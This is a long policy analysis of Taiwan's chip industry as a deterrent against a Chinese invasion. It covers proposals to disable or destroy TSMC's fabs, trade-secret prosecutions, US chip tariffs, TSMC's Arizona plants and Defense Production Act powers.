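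Their precedent is Sweden, which threatened to wreck its iron ore mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War. Germany never invaded, but Sweden also sold it ore for most of the war, so Germany had a steady supply to lose. China's position is different because export controls already keep many of the best AI chips from its companies. The more chips the controls withhold in peacetime, the smaller the shock when a war cuts off the rest. McKinney (2024) acknowledges this problem in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*.

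McKinney and Harris treat destroying the fabs as one part of a package that also includes guerrilla resistance, economic sanctions and a signal that Japan, South Korea and Australia could build nuclear weapons. They write that no single punishment would deter an invasion, but that all of them together might.

### Objections and replies

The Chinese government's Taiwan Affairs Office published a full-page rebuttal of the article. According to McKinney, Beijing and many independent critics argued that China wanted unification long before Taiwan made chips, so chips can't decide whether it invades. McKinney replies that this confuses the reason for wanting Taiwan with the decision to attack. China has wanted the island for 75 years and has not invaded, presumably because the likely losses looked too great, and the chip industry is now part of that calculation. McKinney cites two examples as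 evidence that some Chinese thinkers see it this way. The economist Chen Wenling called in 2022 for seizing TSMC, and a columnist described Taiwan's chip industry as a springboard for China's economy.

McKinney is right that a government can hold a goal for decades and still decide when to act based on what it could lose. However, the two quotations show only that people are discussing the idea, as McKinney more or less concedes, and not how much weight Xi Jinping gives it.

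Eric Chan of the US Air Force argues in a reply to the article that losing the chip industries of both Taiwan and the mainland would be minor compared with the other economic damage China would suffer in any war over Taiwan. Cliff, who summarizes the reply, agrees and points to China's exports to the United States and Japan, worth more than $600 billion a year, most of which would probably stop. Chan's *TSMC*, an article for the Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington think tank, also argues that Xi has accepted large economic losses to strengthen the party's control. Chan thinks only a threat to the party's survival would deter China, and that a chip shortage wouldn't pose one.

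Chan therefore wants the United States and Taiwan to show that they could destroy an invasion force and then wear down the rest of China's military. Cliff supports the first aim but considers the second dangerously escalatory. Cliff also questions whether anyone can calculate what losses Beijing would accept for unification, since China already trades freely with Taiwan and would gain mostly symbolic benefits. Still, Cliff thinks the Broken Nest proposal is worth taking seriously, because anything that would make China lose more by invading helps somewhat. McKinney similarly claimed in 2024 only that disabling the fabs would improve deterrence "on the margin".

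Elbridge Colby, who became US undersecretary of defense for policy in 2025, is also closer to Chan and Cliff than to McKinney and Harris. Before taking office, he said Taiwan should be "laser focusing on implementing a denial defense against invasion", according to *How War in Taiwan Ends* (Foreign Affairs, 2025). That means buying the weapons and doing the training needed to stop a landing. It doesn't settle what should happen to the fabs if the defense fails. Preparing to disable a fab costs far less than preparing to sink a fleet, so the two approaches hardly compete for money.

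Another objection is that Taiwan would have good reasons not to carry out the threat. The threat is useful before an invasion, when it might prevent one. Once Chinese troops had landed, destroying TSMC would not make them leave, and Taiwan's people would have to live with the loss. Its leaders might also prefer to keep the plants to bargain with. McKinney and Harris admit that convincing Beijing would be a major challenge, which is why they suggest an automatic mechanism.

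An automatic mechanism, however, would require someone to define an invasion, and China could try to stay below that threshold by blockading Taiwan or seizing a small outlying island. A false alarm could destroy some of the world's most important factories. The mechanism would also go off when the invasion began, before anyone knew who would win. If an invasion is as hard as McKinney now thinks, Taiwan could repel it after already destroying its own main industry.

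Taiwanese officials have spoken against the idea. In 2023 the defense minister said that Taiwan would not let the United States "blow up TSMC". McKinney blames this reaction partly on a disinformation campaign by sources linked to China, which claimed that Washington planned to bomb the company and almost always left out that the proposal applied only to an invasion. McKinney and Harris also left the decision to Taiwan, not the United States. But Taiwanese leaders had their own reason to object, since the plan called for destroying Taiwan's largest company.

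The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that destroying TSMC would help China, because Taiwan's military needs advanced chips to make missiles. It proposes a chip embargo instead. Losing TSMC's chips seems a minor problem for Taiwan's military in a short war, since missiles mostly use older chips that an army can stockpile.

Critics also point out that destroying TSMC would hurt allies. At a conference in 2023, Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, opposed it, saying it would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney replies that an invasion would itself cause enormous economic damage, and that Flournoy's argument implies the United States should keep buying advanced chips from an occupied Taiwan.

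McKinney's reply is reasonable, but it also weakens the original threat. If war would stop TSMC's exports anyway, destroying the plants would add little to the harm China suffers during the war. The destruction would matter mainly afterwards, when China would otherwise own working fabs and could decide who got their chips. It would then hurt China more than it hurt the allies. So the threat should matter more to a Chinese leader thinking about the decade after a victory than to one who expects the war itself to decide everything.

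Chan would rather Taiwan use TSMC to counter pressure short of war, such as the Chinese fishing boats and dredgers that crowd the waters around Taiwan's outlying islands. Taiwan could slow TSMC's expansion of a plant in Nanjing, or delay chip exports to China, without announcing a reason. Chan notes that American customers accounted for 60 percent of TSMC's sales at the time and Chinese customers for 20 percent, so the company could withstand some retaliation. Taiwan could carry out this threat with little harm to itself and stop at any time, so the threat is more believable than the Broken Nest. But Chan offers it as a response to harassment and does not expect it to prevent an invasion.

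### Disabling the plants without destroying them

The debate changed in May 2024, when Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) reported that the two companies had ways to make the most advanced machines in Taiwan useless. It cited anonymous sources, two of whom said that ASML had reassured Dutch officials about its ability to shut down the EUV machines remotely. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Allies could also withhold spare parts and service, or evacuate the engineers who run the plants. These measures differ most in how quickly they would work and whether anyone could undo them:

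| Measure | Evidence | What it would prevent | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote shut-off of EUV machines | Anonymous sources; no confirmation from ASML | Immediate production of the newest chips | Probably, with ASML's help |
| Withholding parts and service | ASML confirms that its machines need heavy maintenance | Long-term production, once local spares run out | Yes, by resuming deliveries and repairing any damage |
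| Evacuating engineers | A proposal by McKinney and Harris; no public plan | Efficient operation and quick repairs | Partly, if people agree to return |
| Physical destruction | A proposal; Taiwanese officials have spoken against it | Any use of the destroyed equipment | No; replacement would take years |

Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, a longer version of the Bloomberg report, explains that EUV machines need regular servicing and updates, and that ASML can force a remote shut-off as part of that process. The report covers only EUV machines, but TSMC also has many DUV machines, which can make older but still useful chips.

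McKinney welcomes the shut-off as a better way to achieve the purpose of the Broken Nest, because operators could disable all the machines almost at once and with less risk of an accident. The threat is also more credible with ASML and the Dutch government involved, because they would lose less than Taiwan by carrying it out. The Netherlands might still hesitate if it feared Chinese retaliation against ASML, but a war would put most of the company's business in China at risk anyway.

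McKinney writes that the Dutch government has practiced using the shut-off switch, but the published report says only that the Netherlands ran simulations of a possible invasion to assess the risks. Nobody has publicly shown that the switch would work on a machine whose new owners were trying to block it.

A shutdown signal also might not reach the machines, because China could cut the fifteen fiber-optic cables that link Taiwan to the internet before invading. McKinney thinks satellites could help but considers the service that Taiwan has been buying too easy to jam. Machines that stopped unless they regularly received permission to continue would avoid this problem, but then cut cables could shut down Taiwan's fabs even without an invasion. Hackers could also attack any remote-control system in peacetime.

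Withholding parts is slower than a remote shutdown but doesn't depend on a signal getting through. Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. ASML didn't answer The Register's question about a "kill switch", but it confirmed that its equipment requires a lot of maintenance. The same is true of most machines in a fab, so American and Japanese suppliers could stop production too, including on lines that don't use EUV. Congress has considered using this dependence in peacetime by restricting service on machines already in China.

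How long captured fabs could keep running would depend partly on the spare parts and maintenance capacity in Taiwan when the fighting began. TSMC does some routine maintenance itself, and an invader could capture ASML's facilities on the island along with any parts stored there. Removing critical spares during a crisis would shorten the time captured fabs could run, but would also make it harder for TSMC to keep its lines running during a blockade.

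Taiwan's top security official said in 2022 that nobody needed to blow up TSMC, because China couldn't run the plants without foreign suppliers. McKinney calls this almost an invitation to seize them. Chinese engineers have already achieved more with DUV machines than many people expected, and with enough time they might make captured EUV machines work well enough. The disagreement is partly about how long that would take. The plants' dependence on ASML should keep the most advanced lines from running for long after an invasion. It offers less protection over ten or fifteen years, because China may have its own EUV machines by then if the forecasts described earlier are right.

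Chinese engineers could learn from even a disabled machine. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department told ASML in June 2026 that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. According to *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* (Shilov, 2026), ASML denied ever having shipped one there and called the rumors inaccurate. If China captured a plant, its engineers would have many machines instead of one, and could take them apart, compare them and swap parts between them. Copying the design would still be much harder than studying it, because China would also need substitutes for ASML's suppliers.

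**Evacuating engineers.** McKinney and Harris propose that the United States and its allies offer refuge to skilled chip workers and plan with Taipei for their rapid evacuation. A fab's productivity depends heavily on unwritten experience, such as knowing which small change in a machine will soon ruin wafers. Without its engineers, a captured fab might still run but produce many defective chips. Unlike the other measures, evacuation would also benefit allies, because the engineers could work in fabs elsewhere.

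Evacuating Taiwan's chip engineers would be difficult. If 5,000 engineers were essential and each left with three relatives, moving these 20,000 people would take about 100 flights of 200 passengers each, and they would have to leave before China closed the airspace. Evacuating them early would slow the fabs and could convince the rest of the population that the government expected to lose, but waiting for the invasion would probably leave too little time. Some engineers would refuse to go, and China could offer those who stayed high salaries or force them to work.

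**Physical destruction** is the only one of these measures that is permanent. The others could be reversed by updating software, shipping parts or flying people home. McKinney considers permanence an advantage because it makes the threat stronger. But it is also why Taiwan would hesitate, and the loss would be disastrous if the invasion failed. EUV machines cost more than €200 million each, and ASML had shipped more than 200 of them worldwide by May 2024. If half were in Taiwan, replacing them would cost at least €20 billion. That is small next to the estimated losses from a war, but paying it would not make ASML build the machines any faster.

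The reversible measures look better for most purposes. Allies could shut off the machines at the start of an invasion, hold back parts while the fighting continued, and restart the fabs if Taiwan won. If Taiwan lost, they would have more time to decide whether to damage the plants permanently, though by then they might not be able to reach them.

### Theft of know-how

China might not need the plants as much if it could obtain TSMC's methods in peacetime. Taiwan's National Security Act sets heavy penalties for stealing the country's most sensitive industrial processes, which it calls "national core key technologies". The most prominent prosecution under these rules involved a Japanese supplier that benefited from the taking of TSMC's 2-nanometer process, which is one generation after the process used to make Nvidia's Rubin chips.

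Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment. From August 2023, Chen persuaded two former colleagues to open internal files on their work laptops, then photographed the screens with a phone, according to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). Another TSMC employee, Chen Wei-chieh, had no permission to view the files, so he logged in with colleagues' accounts without their knowledge and sent Chen Li-ming photographs of them.

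Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports that the photographs included trade secrets about etching equipment for 2-nanometer production. Prosecutors said Chen Li-ming wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its machines and win more orders from TSMC. TSMC noticed irregularities, investigated and went to the authorities on July 8, 2025. Prosecutors indicted Chen Li-ming and the two former colleagues that August, then added charges against Chen Wei-chieh, the subsidiary and one of its employees in January 2026.

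On April 27, 2026, the court sentenced Chen Li-ming to 10 years in prison and Chen Wei-chieh to six. The other two engineers received three and two years, and the Tokyo Electron employee, whom prosecutors accused of destroying evidence, received a suspended sentence and a fine. The court also fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (nearly $5 million), more than prosecutors had asked for. It may suspend that fine if the company pays the same total to TSMC and the treasury. This was the first case of its kind against a company. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh in July, making their sentences final.

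Tokyo Electron said after the first indictments that it had found no evidence of the technology reaching anyone else. But investigators found other TSMC secrets in the subsidiary's cloud storage, including material on chipmaking below 14 nanometers. The leak required little more than a phone and a few cooperative colleagues, and it went on for nearly two years before TSMC reported it. Long prison sentences may deter others, but they can't recover photographs that someone has already passed on.

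In July 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged four former TSMC employees with stealing technology that they allegedly intended to transfer to China, according to *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Chen, 2026). *TSMC 기밀 중국에 넘기려다 덜미…대만 검찰, 前직원 징역 7년 구형* (헤럴드경제 미주판, 2026) reports that prosecutors accused the group of copying 21 trade secrets and planning to recruit chip specialists for China, and asked for seven years in prison for one former employee.

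Engineers adjust a chipmaking process to particular machines, so a Chinese company without EUV machines can't simply follow documents stolen from a fab that has them. The same documents would be much more useful to an invader who had also captured the machines, especially if the original engineers had left. Enforcing trade secret laws in peacetime therefore makes evacuating engineers more effective in a war.

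### The silicon shield and the network behind TSMC

Whether any of this affects Beijing's decision depends on the "silicon shield", an older idea that Taiwan's chips deter a Chinese attack. McKinney traces the phrase to a 2000 newspaper article by Craig Addison and explains it by comparing Taiwan's chips to Kuwait's oil. In this account, China would not attack because it knows the United States would intervene to protect a resource it couldn't do without. As Chinese companies also came to depend on Taiwan's chips, people added a second reason, that an attack would hurt China's own economy.

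The comparison with Kuwait is only partly reassuring, because a valuable resource can attract an invader as well as a defender. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 partly for its oil, and the United States went to war only afterwards. The shield also requires Beijing to believe that Washington would fight for chips, and McKinney and Harris wrote their article because they doubted that Beijing believed this.

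Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, argue that TSMC's dependence on foreign suppliers is what protects Taiwan, and that the shield theory gets this mechanism wrong. TSMC needs machines from the Netherlands, chemicals from Japan and design software from the United States, and China can't capture any of these by taking Taiwan. If TSMC could make chips using only Taiwanese inputs, they write, China would have a reason to invade, because it could seize the fabs and take the lead in the industry. They call the supplier network a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers joined their shields together.

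The claim draws on their academic study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), which examines which international crises escalated and compares ordinary trade with trade in goods that rely on inputs from several countries. The study uses qualitative comparative analysis, which records the conditions present in each crisis and identifies combinations that regularly occur with escalation or restraint. It concludes that complex supply chains discourage escalation on the whole, and illustrates how with the relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington over semiconductors.

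An earlier conference paper, *Complex Global Value Chains and Economic Interdependence* (2023), described the new variable as "internationally sourced inputs of traded goods". This is an imperfect measure of chokepoints because it includes inputs from suppliers that could be replaced. A carmaker that buys parts from ten countries could replace most of its suppliers, whereas TSMC could not replace ASML. A link between foreign inputs and peace would therefore support the broad theory without showing that chokepoints produce the effect.

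The crises are also an imperfect test. Countries that share complex supply chains tend to be rich, and many are allies, so they may avoid war for other reasons. If supply chains prevent some disputes from becoming crises, a dataset of crises will omit those disputes and could understate the effect.

The evidence on Taiwan itself is weaker still. China did not invade between 1949 and TSMC's founding in 1987, so something else must have deterred it then, and American and Taiwanese forces could still explain much of its restraint today. We can't separate their effect from TSMC's using a single case in which no invasion happened.

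The network argument also covers only one reason for invading. It gives good reason to think that China couldn't profit quickly from captured fabs, but a government that wanted Taiwan for national pride would lose little if the fabs were useless. In the formula, the dependence on foreign inputs removes the fabs' value from *V* but leaves everything else that Beijing wants from Taiwan, which Cliff considers almost entirely symbolic. Pham and Scholten go too far when they call an invasion "self-defeating" because of TSMC's dependencies, unless they can show that chips are a large part of what China wants.

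Their study also warns that moving production home can unintentionally make war more likely. For chips, the effect depends on which parts of production move. A TSMC plant in Arizona still needs ASML's machines and Japanese chemicals, so building it doesn't make a captured fab in Taiwan any easier to run. But it does reduce what American companies would lose if Taiwan's fabs stopped, which weakens one of Washington's reasons to defend the island.

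## Building chip plants in the United States and directing their output

Disabling Taiwan's fabs would keep them from China, but it would also leave the United States and its allies without the chips they make. A blockade of Taiwan can't reach a fab in Arizona, and American law gives the government strong powers over what plants on US soil make and who gets their output. Those powers don't extend to the plants in Asia that turn Arizona's wafers into finished AI chips.

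### The tariff and the trade agreement

On January 14, 2026, President Trump put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Supply Chain Dive. He used Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. His proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), cites a Commerce Department finding that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of those it needs.

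The tariff has so many exemptions that it barely affects American buyers. Importers don't pay it on chips for data centers in the United States, research, startups, repairs, government use, or most consumer and industrial products. The law firm White & Case's summary, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, describes the covered chips as those not intended for use in the United States. The proclamation also rules out the usual refund on re-exported goods. In practice, the tariff works mainly as a fee on chips that pass through the United States on the way to foreign buyers. This fits Trump's announcement in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received 25 percent.

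Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, found that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, largely untaxed because of the data center exemption. If the tariff had applied to all of them, importers would have owed about $36 billion. The Commerce Department had to report on the data center market by July 1 so that Trump could reconsider the exemption, but it had published nothing by late August, according to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. Stan cites a technology industry association's estimate that ending the exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year. The estimate may be too high, since the association's members would pay much of the tariff.

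The proclamation also describes a possible second phase, with broad chip tariffs and relief for companies that invest in American production. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that such a tariff was coming, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. The administration proposed new tariffs under a different law in November but left out chips because Section 232 already covers them, 안 (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper ETNews.

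The threat of broad tariffs gives Taiwanese companies a reason to value the agreement that the United States and Taiwan signed on January 15. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* sets out the terms. Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government is to guarantee another $250 billion in credit, repaying lenders if borrowers default. In return, the United States capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent, down from 20 percent (Baker McKenzie 2026), and promised Taiwanese chipmakers duty-free quotas under any future chip tariff.

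Under the agreement, a company building an American fab can import chips tariff-free, up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity during construction and 1.5 times its new capacity after completion. For a fab that could make 20,000 wafers a month, the quota would be 50,000 wafers' worth of chips a month during construction and 30,000 afterward. Even after the fab opened, Taiwan could supply 60 percent of what the company sold in the United States tariff-free. The agreement therefore rewards companies for adding American capacity without requiring them to stop relying on Taiwan.

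The investment pledge is less firm than it sounds. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the agreement for TSMC's decision in July to spend another $100 billion in Arizona. But on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei attributed the decision to demand from American customers and said the company had no firm schedule. TSMC might have built many of these plants without the agreement, and it could slow construction if demand fell.

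The Commerce Department's summary doesn't mention any American commitment to defend Taiwan. Beijing had called the deal "an economic plunder" the day before the announcement, according to a news story carried by LexisNexis.

### What Arizona makes now

TSMC's planned spending in Arizona has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. At a groundbreaking on December 4, 2026, Trump put it at $365 billion, but GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the lower figure. The $265 billion would pay for 12 plants, including fabs and packaging plants, but only one of the 12 is making chips.

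| Plant | Process | Status | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | 4-nanometer | Operating | Since late 2024 |
| Fab 2 | 3-nanometer | Building finished; crews are installing equipment | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Fab 3 | 2-nanometer and its successor, A16 | Equipment due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fab 4 | 2-nanometer and A16 | Site preparation in July 2026 | Around 2030 |
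| Fab 5 | Not announced | Groundbreaking in December 2026 | No date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction in 2026 | Reportedly by 2028 |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the equipment dates for the later fabs, and Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) gives the target for the packaging plant. In October, TSMC moved the date for the 3-nanometer fab forward slightly, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese account of its earnings call. Even after a fab is built and its tools are in place, a company can need up to a year to test the lines and raise output, as TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025) reports.

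TSMC promises only "tens of thousands" of wafers a month from Arizona. Outside estimates for the 4-nanometer fab are mostly between 20,000 and 30,000. At 25,000 wafers a month and $18,000 each, the fab would bring in about $1.35 billion a quarter. TSMC's revenue from 5-nanometer and newer processes (which include 4-nanometer) was around $25 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so Arizona's share of the company's advanced output would be about 5 percent, give or take a point or two depending on the true output and price.

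The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* reports that the yield (the share of chips that work) at TSMC's Arizona fab is comparable to yields in Taiwan. The evidence so far is therefore against early critics, who doubted that TSMC could run a fab well in the United States. The fab costs more to run, however. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. At mid-2026 revenue, three points would be about $1.2 billion a quarter, which TSMC can easily afford with a gross margin of 67.7 percent.

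Arizona is also several years behind Taiwan. TSMC began 3-nanometer production in Taiwan in late 2022, nearly five years before the planned start in Arizona. The company starts its newest processes in Taiwan because they need to be close to its research staff, as Wei explained on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The 4-nanometer fab in Arizona can make Nvidia's Blackwell processors, and in October 2025 the two companies showed the first Blackwell wafer made there. But the fab can't make Nvidia's newer Rubin processors, which need the 3-nanometer process.

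In the long term, TSMC wants to expand its Arizona site into a much larger "gigafab" cluster, its term for a site that makes more than 100,000 wafers a month, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. In 2025 Wei said that about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips would eventually be in Arizona.

Intel and Samsung also have advanced fabs in the United States. Intel, in which the US government bought a stake of about 10 percent in August 2025, makes chips in Arizona with 18A, its most advanced process. Samsung is equipping a fab in Taylor, Texas, and signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 to make AI chips for Tesla. Neither could quickly take over TSMC's orders. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says that adopting a new foundry's process and raising output takes about five years. He has an interest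 in discouraging customers from leaving, but the lead times are long, and customers would still have to redesign each chip during a war.

### What would still come from Asia

Packaging is the largest gap. TSMC has no finished packaging plant in the United States, so wafers for AI chips made in Arizona have to cross the Pacific to become usable processors. In a blockade of Taiwan, the Arizona fab could keep making wafers, but nobody could use them. Packaging was scarce even without a war. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the shortage was limiting customers' growth and that he welcomed EMIB-T, a competing method from Intel. Intel packages chips in New Mexico, which makes it the best American fallback, but a processor designed for TSMC's packaging needs changes and testing before Intel can package it.

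High-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from South Korea, would be the next problem. Micron is American but makes most of its high-bandwidth memory in Taiwan and Japan. It is building a memory fab in Idaho that is due to start production in 2027. SK hynix plans a memory-packaging plant in Indiana, but it would use memory chips from Korea.

Materials are a smaller worry. Arizona's fabs are closer to American helium than any fab in Asia, and the Taiwanese company GlobalWafers makes blank silicon wafers in Texas. But Arizona's fabs also need the same Japanese chemicals and foreign spare parts as TSMC's plants in Taiwan. A blockade of Taiwan alone wouldn't stop those deliveries, but every other fab in the alliance would need the same parts.

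The Arizona site also depends on Taiwan for expertise. In 2024, about half of its 2,200 employees had come from there. The American staff has gained experience since then, but engineers in Taiwan still develop each new process. If the site lost contact with them, it could probably keep making its existing chips, but starting production of a new generation would be much harder.

These gaps determine how much of its own demand for AI chips the United States could meet without Taiwan. Suppose American buyers want 10 million large processors a year, each made from two dies (the individual chips cut from a wafer). A wafer yields about 45 good dies of that size. If the 4-nanometer fab made nothing else, its 300,000 wafers a year would supply 6.75 million processors, or 68 percent of demand.

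The United States could currently package almost no AI processors. By 2030, new plants might process 10,000 to 20,000 packaging wafers a month. At 16 processors per wafer, they could package 1.9 to 3.8 million processors a year.

| Step | Share of US demand in late 2026 | Share around 2030, if demand doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 68%, one generation old | Over 100% at 100,000 wafers a month |
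| Advanced packaging | Close to zero | 10 to 19% |
| High-bandwidth memory made in the US | Close to zero | Small |

The scarcest production step limits how many AI chips the United States can make. Without Taiwan, the country could meet almost none of its demand for new AI chips today, and perhaps 10 to 19 percent around 2030, as long as memory still arrived from South Korea. These estimates are rough, and the one for packaging is the least certain because companies have published little about planned capacity. Doubling packaging capacity would double the share of demand met, but adding another fab would not increase it. For a government preparing for war, the next dollar of subsidy is probably better spent on packaging and memory than on wafers.

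### How the government could direct a fab's output

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president decide whose orders a company fills first. The Pentagon places around 300,000 priority orders a year under the act. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

A priority-rated order for AI chips would work like this:

1. The Pentagon orders 10,000 processors from Nvidia and marks the contract with a rating. DO is the ordinary rating, and DX, for the most urgent programs, takes precedence over DO.
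2. Nvidia generally has to accept the order and put it ahead of unrated ones if it would otherwise miss the delivery date.
3. Nvidia passes the rating on to its American suppliers, including TSMC's subsidiary in Arizona, which has to reschedule its own production if necessary.
4. Customers whose orders slip can't win damages from companies for delays caused by complying with the act.

The law applies to all companies operating in the United States, including foreign-owned ones. A willful violation carries a fine of only $10,000 or up to a year in prison, but the government can also get a court order. A separate law from 1948 lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain military orders. TSMC would have little reason to refuse, since Taiwan would be under attack and the United States would be its most important protector.

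A large order for AI processors would probably affect Apple first. According to GeekRadar, TSMC's Arizona fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026. If each wafer yields 500 to 800 of them, Apple uses 125,000 to 200,000 wafers a year, about half of what the fab is likely to produce. Using that capacity for AI processors instead would add many more of them without a new building, although the first wafers would take months to finish.

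For larger changes, the president can allocate materials, services and facilities. The government could make a fab reserve part of its capacity for rated orders, tell it what to produce, or limit how much any one customer receives. To control a product's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't meet defense needs in other ways without seriously disrupting that market. In a Taiwan war, AI chips would probably meet both conditions. Officials would still have to rank uses such as intelligence work, weapons design, hospital care and training new commercial models.

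A rated order can't make a company produce something it lacks the equipment to make. Nvidia also couldn't use one to compel a packaging plant in Taiwan or a memory maker in South Korea, because rated orders have no legal force there. The Pentagon and several allies, including South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, have agreed to ask their companies to prioritize each other's defense orders. Foreign companies' participation is largely voluntary, however. The act does allow the government to pay for new capacity through loans, grants and purchase guarantees. This support could fund packaging lines before a war but would be too slow once one had begun.

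Taking chips for domestic use could also backfire. In April 2020 the US government used the act to keep masks and other protective equipment in the country, and the manufacturer 3M warned that other countries might retaliate. If the United States kept every processor made in Arizona, South Korea would have less reason to keep sending memory chips. An agreement to share the finished chips would probably get the United States more of them than an export ban would.

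### The Nexperia dispute

In 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by China's Wingtech, but it could control only the company's management, not its supply chain. Nexperia makes simple parts, such as diodes and transistors, that often cost a few cents each, and cars use hundreds of them. Its wafer fabs are in Germany and Britain, but it packaged about 70 percent of its European-made chips in China, mostly in Dongguan.

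On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister issued an order covering the chipmaker Nexperia under a 1952 law on the availability of goods, which had never been used before. The order allowed the minister to block or reverse company decisions for a year, including moves of equipment or know-how abroad. The minister cited serious governance failures and the risk that Europe would lose Nexperia's technology. In a separate case brought by Nexperia executives, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management.

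China responded on October 4 by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants and their subcontractors. Nexperia's European fabs could still make wafers, but the company could no longer deliver most of its finished chips. Later that month Nexperia stopped sending wafers to its Dongguan plant, saying the plant had not met payment terms. The Chinese operation began to act as an independent company.

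The shortage affected carmakers within weeks. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico, cut production in the United States and Canada, and estimated that the shortage would reduce its annual operating profit by 150 billion yen, almost $1 billion. Other companies make similar parts, but carmakers must test replacements before using them, and those companies had little spare capacity.

China began allowing exports for civilian use in November, after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce. The Dutch minister suspended the order on November 19, seven weeks after issuing it, but the company remained split. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management and kept Zhang suspended. The European side was looking for packaging capacity elsewhere, and the Chinese side for other wafers.

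The order had some success, since the wafer fabs stayed in Europe and kept working. But the minister took control before securing another way to package the chips, and China could block deliveries within days. The Dutch government had legal authority over the company's headquarters but not the plant in Dongguan.

TSMC's Arizona site has a similar weakness because its wafers are packaged overseas. In a blockade, the United States and TSMC would still be on the same side. If China took Taiwan, however, Beijing would control TSMC's headquarters, and Washington would face much the same dispute as the Netherlands did over Nexperia. The president could use emergency economic powers to keep the parent company from directing the American subsidiary, but Beijing could then withhold packaging, engineering help and new processes. Nexperia's parts were hard to replace even though each cost only a few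 cents, and AI processors have far fewer substitutes.

### Whether relocation weakens Taiwan's protection

Many people in Taiwan worry that the United States will lose interest in defending them once it can make its own chips, which would weaken the silicon shield. In March 2025, Ma Ying-jeou, a former president from the opposition Kuomintang, accused the government of handing over TSMC as a protection fee. Taiwan would lose jobs and tax revenue in any case, but the greater fear is that it would lose American protection as well.

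Lutnick, by contrast, has argued that making more chips at home would help the United States defend Taiwan. In September 2025 he said the country should make half of the chips it needs, because it could hardly protect Taiwan if it depended on the island for 95 percent of them. American forces would need weapons and equipment that contain chips, and a president who feared running out might hesitate to fight. This is a reasonable argument about the ability to defend Taiwan, but it doesn't answer the Taiwanese concern that the United States would have less reason to do so if it no longer needed the island's chips.

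Supporters of relocation also argue that shared production ties the United States and Taiwan together. TSMC employs thousands of Americans and buys from American suppliers, and its largest customers have a reason to lobby for the company's safety. Goldstein expects a similar effect but sees it as a danger. However, workers and customers in Arizona would mainly want the Arizona plants to keep running. They would have a strong interest in Taiwan's defense only if those plants couldn't run without Taiwan.

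The chip plants in Arizona can't yet run without Taiwan's packaging plants, research and engineers. The United States therefore still has most of its old interest in the island, but the Arizona plants offer little insurance against losing it. If they could run more independently, they would better protect the chip supply, but that supply would depend less on Taiwan's survival. Officials who promise Americans full independence therefore can't also promise Taiwanese that American reliance on their chips will protect them as much as before.

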